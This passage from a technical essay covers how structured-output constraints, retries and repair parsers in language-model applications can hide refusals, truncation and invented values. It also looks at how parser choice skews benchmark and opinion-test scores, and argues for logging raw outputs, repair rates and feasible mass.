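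Both kinds of refusal are easy to miss. Anthropic sends its refusals with HTTP status code 200, which means success, and charges for the tokens. In a sample response from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the refusal has the finish reason "stop", the value for a normal ending. A monitor that counts only error codes or finish reasons would miss this refusal.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends retrying a refused request on another model. This is reasonable if the first model was too cautious. But if the application shows only the second model's answer, the user can't tell that the first one refused.

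Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists several reasons for stopping text generation early, including safety violations, forbidden terms and possible copyright violations. If a filter blocks a streamed response, the content is empty. None of the listed reasons covers a model that declines in its own words. If the output must follow a schema, such a model presumably has to write its refusal into a text field or give an answer, and either would look like a normal ending.

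All three companies report when a response runs out of tokens. An application that repairs broken JSON needs this information. Suppose a model is listing 60 drug interactions and reaches its limit after 40. A repair library that closes the open brackets produces a valid list of 40 that looks complete. The reported finish reason may be the only sign that 20 are missing, so the software has to check it before repairing the text.

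A mask can also cause truncation, as with the endlessly opened braces described earlier. OpenAI's older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, can produce an endless run of spaces if the prompt never asks for JSON. OpenAI now rejects JSON-mode requests unless the word "JSON" appears in the context.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

The exception for refusals covers requests that the model declines for safety reasons, but not inputs that lack the requested information. Suppose a schema requires an email address as a string, and the source text contains none. Every valid output must have some string in that field, and the most plausible string may be an invented address.

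OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, so it can make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Google Cloud explains that if a field is required and the prompt has too little context, the model answers mainly from its training data. Both effects occur because the valid set contains no output that leaves the field blank.

Allowing a value that means "missing" can keep a model from inventing information. In an example from Google Cloud, a model converts a written weather forecast into JSON. The forecast gives no wind speed for Wednesday, but the schema requires the field. Because the schema also allows null, the model outputs null instead of an invented speed. OpenAI's product requires every field in a schema, so developers also use null to make a field optional.

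Allowing null lets the model return no value when it doesn't know the answer, but it may still guess. Google's *Structured outputs* therefore advises developers to validate the values and plan for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. Counting nulls is also useful because a sudden rise may mean the input documents have changed.

### Checking the answer after generation

Developers can also let the model write freely, check the finished text, and send any error back to the model for another attempt. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) compared this method with constrained decoding on 9,558 real-world JSON schemas. Checking and retrying covered 95% of the schemas, while some popular constrained decoders covered about 50%. It typically took an extra 1 to 3 seconds per schema.

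The study gives several reasons for the low coverage. These decoders use context-free grammars, which cannot express some rules. For example, to enforce a rule that all items in a list must be different, the decoder has to remember every earlier item. Tokens also don't line up with the grammar's units. A single token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it.

The number of states a decoder has to track can also grow quickly. In Anthropic's product, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. The company allows at most 24 optional fields across all schemas in a request, and stops preparing a grammar after 180 seconds.

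The comparison probably overstates how well retrying works, as the study partly acknowledges, because models have seen a lot of JSON in training. With a rare format, a model might need many more attempts. Retrying with feedback also differs from the rejection sampling described earlier because the error message changes the prompt, so the accepted outputs aren't guaranteed to follow the ideal distribution.

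The clearest advantage of this method is that every failed attempt produces an error that a developer can count. Whether anyone does count it depends on the validator, the code that checks the output. The open-source library Guardrails AI, for example, lets a developer choose what happens after a failed check:

- Raise an error. The failure stops the program or appears in its ordinary error log.
- Ask again. The failure disappears if the next attempt succeeds, unless the program keeps a count of attempts.
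- Fix the value. The failure disappears immediately, unless the program keeps the original value as well.

Guardrails AI can also record a failure without correcting it. Its result object holds both the raw and the validated output, so an application can keep the evidence by saving both. LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, has a function called *with_structured_output* that returns only the parsed result by default. Developers must set `include_raw` to get the raw response too.

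A few retries can hide a large change. Suppose the program makes up to three attempts, each failing independently with the same probability.

| Failures on the first attempt | Failures after three attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |

If a model update raises the first-attempt failure rate from 2% to 10%, users will almost never notice, because retries keep the rate of final failures close to zero. Only a count of first-attempt failures shows the problem. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, so retries are less effective than the table suggests.

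### How a parser changes a test score

Benchmarks also need parsers, and the choice of parser can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and return a JSON object with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. The table compares strict scores with lenient ones, for which a fallback parser searched the whole output for the answer. The last column shows the strict score, averaged over five runs, after an automated system had rewritten the prompt.

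| Model and benchmark | Forgiving score | Strict score | Strict score, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 95.7% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 32.0% | 0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 47.5% | 0% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, Gemma and GPT-4o (now an old model) scored zero under strict parsing because they wrapped their JSON in Markdown code fences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read samples of each model's outputs and revised the prompt over several rounds, adding an instruction to both models not to use fences. The new strict scores are almost the same as the old lenient ones, so deleting the fences before parsing would probably have worked as well on this benchmark. Rewriting the prompt makes more sense when the developer can't change the software that reads the output.

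The study's most striking figure is less informative because it follows from the design. Models that solved up to 85% of the problems scored zero under strict scoring when they had no system prompt, but nothing in that setup asked them for JSON.

Galeone and colleagues also tested masking on GSM8K. Qwen's strict score was 74.3% with the original JSON prompt and 46.9% with a mask. But the masked version used a prompt without format instructions, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Masked generation took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain generation.

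A forgiving parser can accept right answers that a strict one rejects, but it can also accept wrong answers. Some outputs in this study were valid JSON with a wrong final answer. A text search found the right number somewhere in the reasoning in 15–21% of the failures, but a language model judged that the reasoning actually led to the right answer in only 1.5–1.8%. In most of the other cases, the number had probably turned up by accident, for example as an intermediate result. A parser that accepted any matching number would have marked all of them correct.

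Forgiving parsers can also miss right answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a forgiving score of 4.1% on MATH with no system prompt, but a *strict* score of 40.0% with the rewritten prompt. The rewritten prompt may have made the model somewhat better at mathematics, but it is more likely that the fallback parser missed most of the earlier answers than that the prompt made the model ten times better.

A strict parser can even accept a damaged answer. LaTeX math and JSON both use backslashes, and in JSON `\t` stands for a tab and `\f` for a form feed (an old printer command). A parser rejects `\sqrt` inside a JSON string because `\s` has no meaning in JSON, but it accepts `\frac{1}{2}` and returns a form feed followed by `rac{1}{2}`. Galeone and colleagues give `\times` as an example that the parser rejects, but the JSON standard allows `\t`, so the parser would accept it and return a tab followed by `imes`.

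Silent damage of this kind may have affected Llama's scores on MATH. Of the outputs that parsed, only 18% were right with the original prompt, which suggested LaTeX, and 50% were right with a new prompt that asked for plain text such as "3/4". The prompts also differed in other ways, so measuring the effect of lost backslashes would require comparing the raw outputs with the parsed ones.

### Forced choice in opinion tests

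Unlike mathematics benchmarks, tests of a model's opinions have no answer key, so researchers can't check whether forcing an answer has moved the result closer to the truth.

The Political Compass Test asks how strongly a person agrees or disagrees with 62 statements, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most earlier studies using the test had forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave substantially different answers when they were free to respond in other ways, and their answers also depended on how the prompt forced them to choose. They expressed different views again when asked open-ended questions on the same topics.

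Suppose a model that can answer freely agrees with 30 out of 100 statements, disagrees with 20 and declines to take a side on 50. If forcing it to take a side changes only the 50 neutral responses, the final level of agreement could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Dropping the neutral responses gives 60%. Missing probability left the same kind of range in Solomonoff's predictor, and any single figure from such a range reflects a choice by the researcher.

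Half is a realistic share, since Llama2-7b-Chat, an old model discussed in the introduction, sometimes refused that often. Newer models may decline less, but the arithmetic is the same for any model, so researchers who force a choice in a test should also report how often the model declined when it was free to.

### Whether software should tolerate faults

Engineers argued about forgiving parsers long before language models existed. Early internet designers followed the robustness principle, under which programs should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped programs by different authors work together even when some contained mistakes.

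In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticize a common reading of this principle. If receivers quietly accept a malformed message, its sender has no reason to fix the fault. Other programs then come to depend on the fault, and new receivers have to tolerate it too, so over time it becomes part of the standard in practice. They propose active maintenance instead, in which the people responsible for a protocol keep correcting both the specification and the programs that use it.

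One of their examples is JSON. Its original specification didn't define how to handle repeated field names and some kinds of number, so parsers handled them differently. A later, stricter version of the format excluded these cases, but few parsers enforce it.

The case for tolerance is also strong. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) modified a compiler so that programs keep running after certain memory errors. If a program tries to write outside the memory set aside for some data, the system discards the write. If it tries to read from there, the system supplies an invented value. They tested five programs, including the Apache web server and the Sendmail mail server. Inputs that crashed the ordinary versions, or exposed them to attack, did not stop the modified ones from serving their users.

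Inventing a value is less risky than it sounds in these programs because they handle each request mostly on its own. A bad value usually affects one email or web page and then disappears. This reasoning is weaker for a system that stores its outputs. A calendar entry with the wrong length, like those in Ray's experiment, stays in the calendar and affects later decisions.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Rinard and colleagues recognized that their method could hide errors from developers, so they gave the compiler an option to log each one. Thomson and Schinazi mainly object to tolerance that removes the pressure to fix a fault. A program can keep working and still report the fault to someone who can fix it.

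A reasonable policy also depends on how much guessing the repair requires. Removing a code fence leaves the JSON inside unchanged, so it probably does no harm beyond hiding the model's habit of adding one. Adding a missing brace to the team record in the introduction requires guessing whether Bob belongs to the team. Software should probably remove the fence and count how often it does so, but reject the broken record or ask the model again.

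In one aviation accident, automatic correction hid a growing problem. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1986) concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The position of the control wheel showed how large the correction had become, but the captain was concentrating on the airspeed.

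### What a log needs

The aircraft displayed the size of the correction, but nothing drew the captain's attention to it. Software that repairs outputs often has no such display. A log can make failures visible only if it contains four kinds of information and someone reads it.

A deployed system has to log the raw output, because nobody can reconstruct it from the repaired version. For text, this means the unparsed response and its stop reason. For a robot, it means the proposed action, and for forecasts, the original probabilities.

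Raw outputs may contain private data. Anthropic's Java library includes the full response in its error message when parsing fails, and the company advises against logging that message directly if the response may be sensitive. A developer could save raw outputs for a limited time or for a small sample, and otherwise keep only the other three kinds of information.

**The log should record whether each output was corrected and by how much.** A flag can distinguish outputs that were valid from the start from those that repair made valid. The size of the correction, measured as characters changed for text or distance moved for forecasts and actions, helps separate trivial corrections from serious ones. Size alone can mislead, because the single brace that moves Bob out of the team is a smaller edit than removing a code fence, yet it changes what the output means. The log should also name the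 kind of repair.

Under a mask, there is no raw output to log, so a system can log the feasible mass at each token instead. The product of these values over a whole text can hide a single low one. One token at 0.08 and 24 tokens at 0.9 both give a product of about 0.08, but the first may be a suppressed refusal, while the others may only reflect a preference for different spacing. Saving the lowest value and its position distinguishes the two cases. A high feasible mass doesn't rule out bias, as the three-bit example showed.

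Developers who run an open model can record the feasible mass at each step of decoding. The status fields that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for their hosted products don't include it. Developers who use those products can send a random sample of requests with the schema in the prompt but no mask, and count how many answers are valid. If the prompt is the same, the share of valid answers estimates the same quantity as the average product of feasible masses. If 900 out of 1,000 answers are valid, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. The estimate is rougher for products that add their own instructions to the prompt, because the unmasked requests lack those instructions.

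A change in the repair rate is often informative, though a single repair rarely is. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a day and normally repairs 2% of the outputs. If a model update raises this to 6%, the daily count goes from about 20 to about 60. Chance alone seldom moves the count by more than 9, so the change would be obvious within a day. Tracking only parsing errors after repair would miss it, because that count would stay at zero.

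The repair rate is most useful when the log separates refusals, truncations, retries and repairs, and records the model, prompt and schema versions. Gemma's fences appeared in every output under one prompt and almost none under another. Averaging over both prompts would produce a moderate repair rate and hide the cause.

A log helps the developer, but the person reading the output usually can't see it, so the application has to show the warning with the answer. It could mark a list as incomplete, show that a second model answered after the first declined, or display "not stated" where the model returned null.
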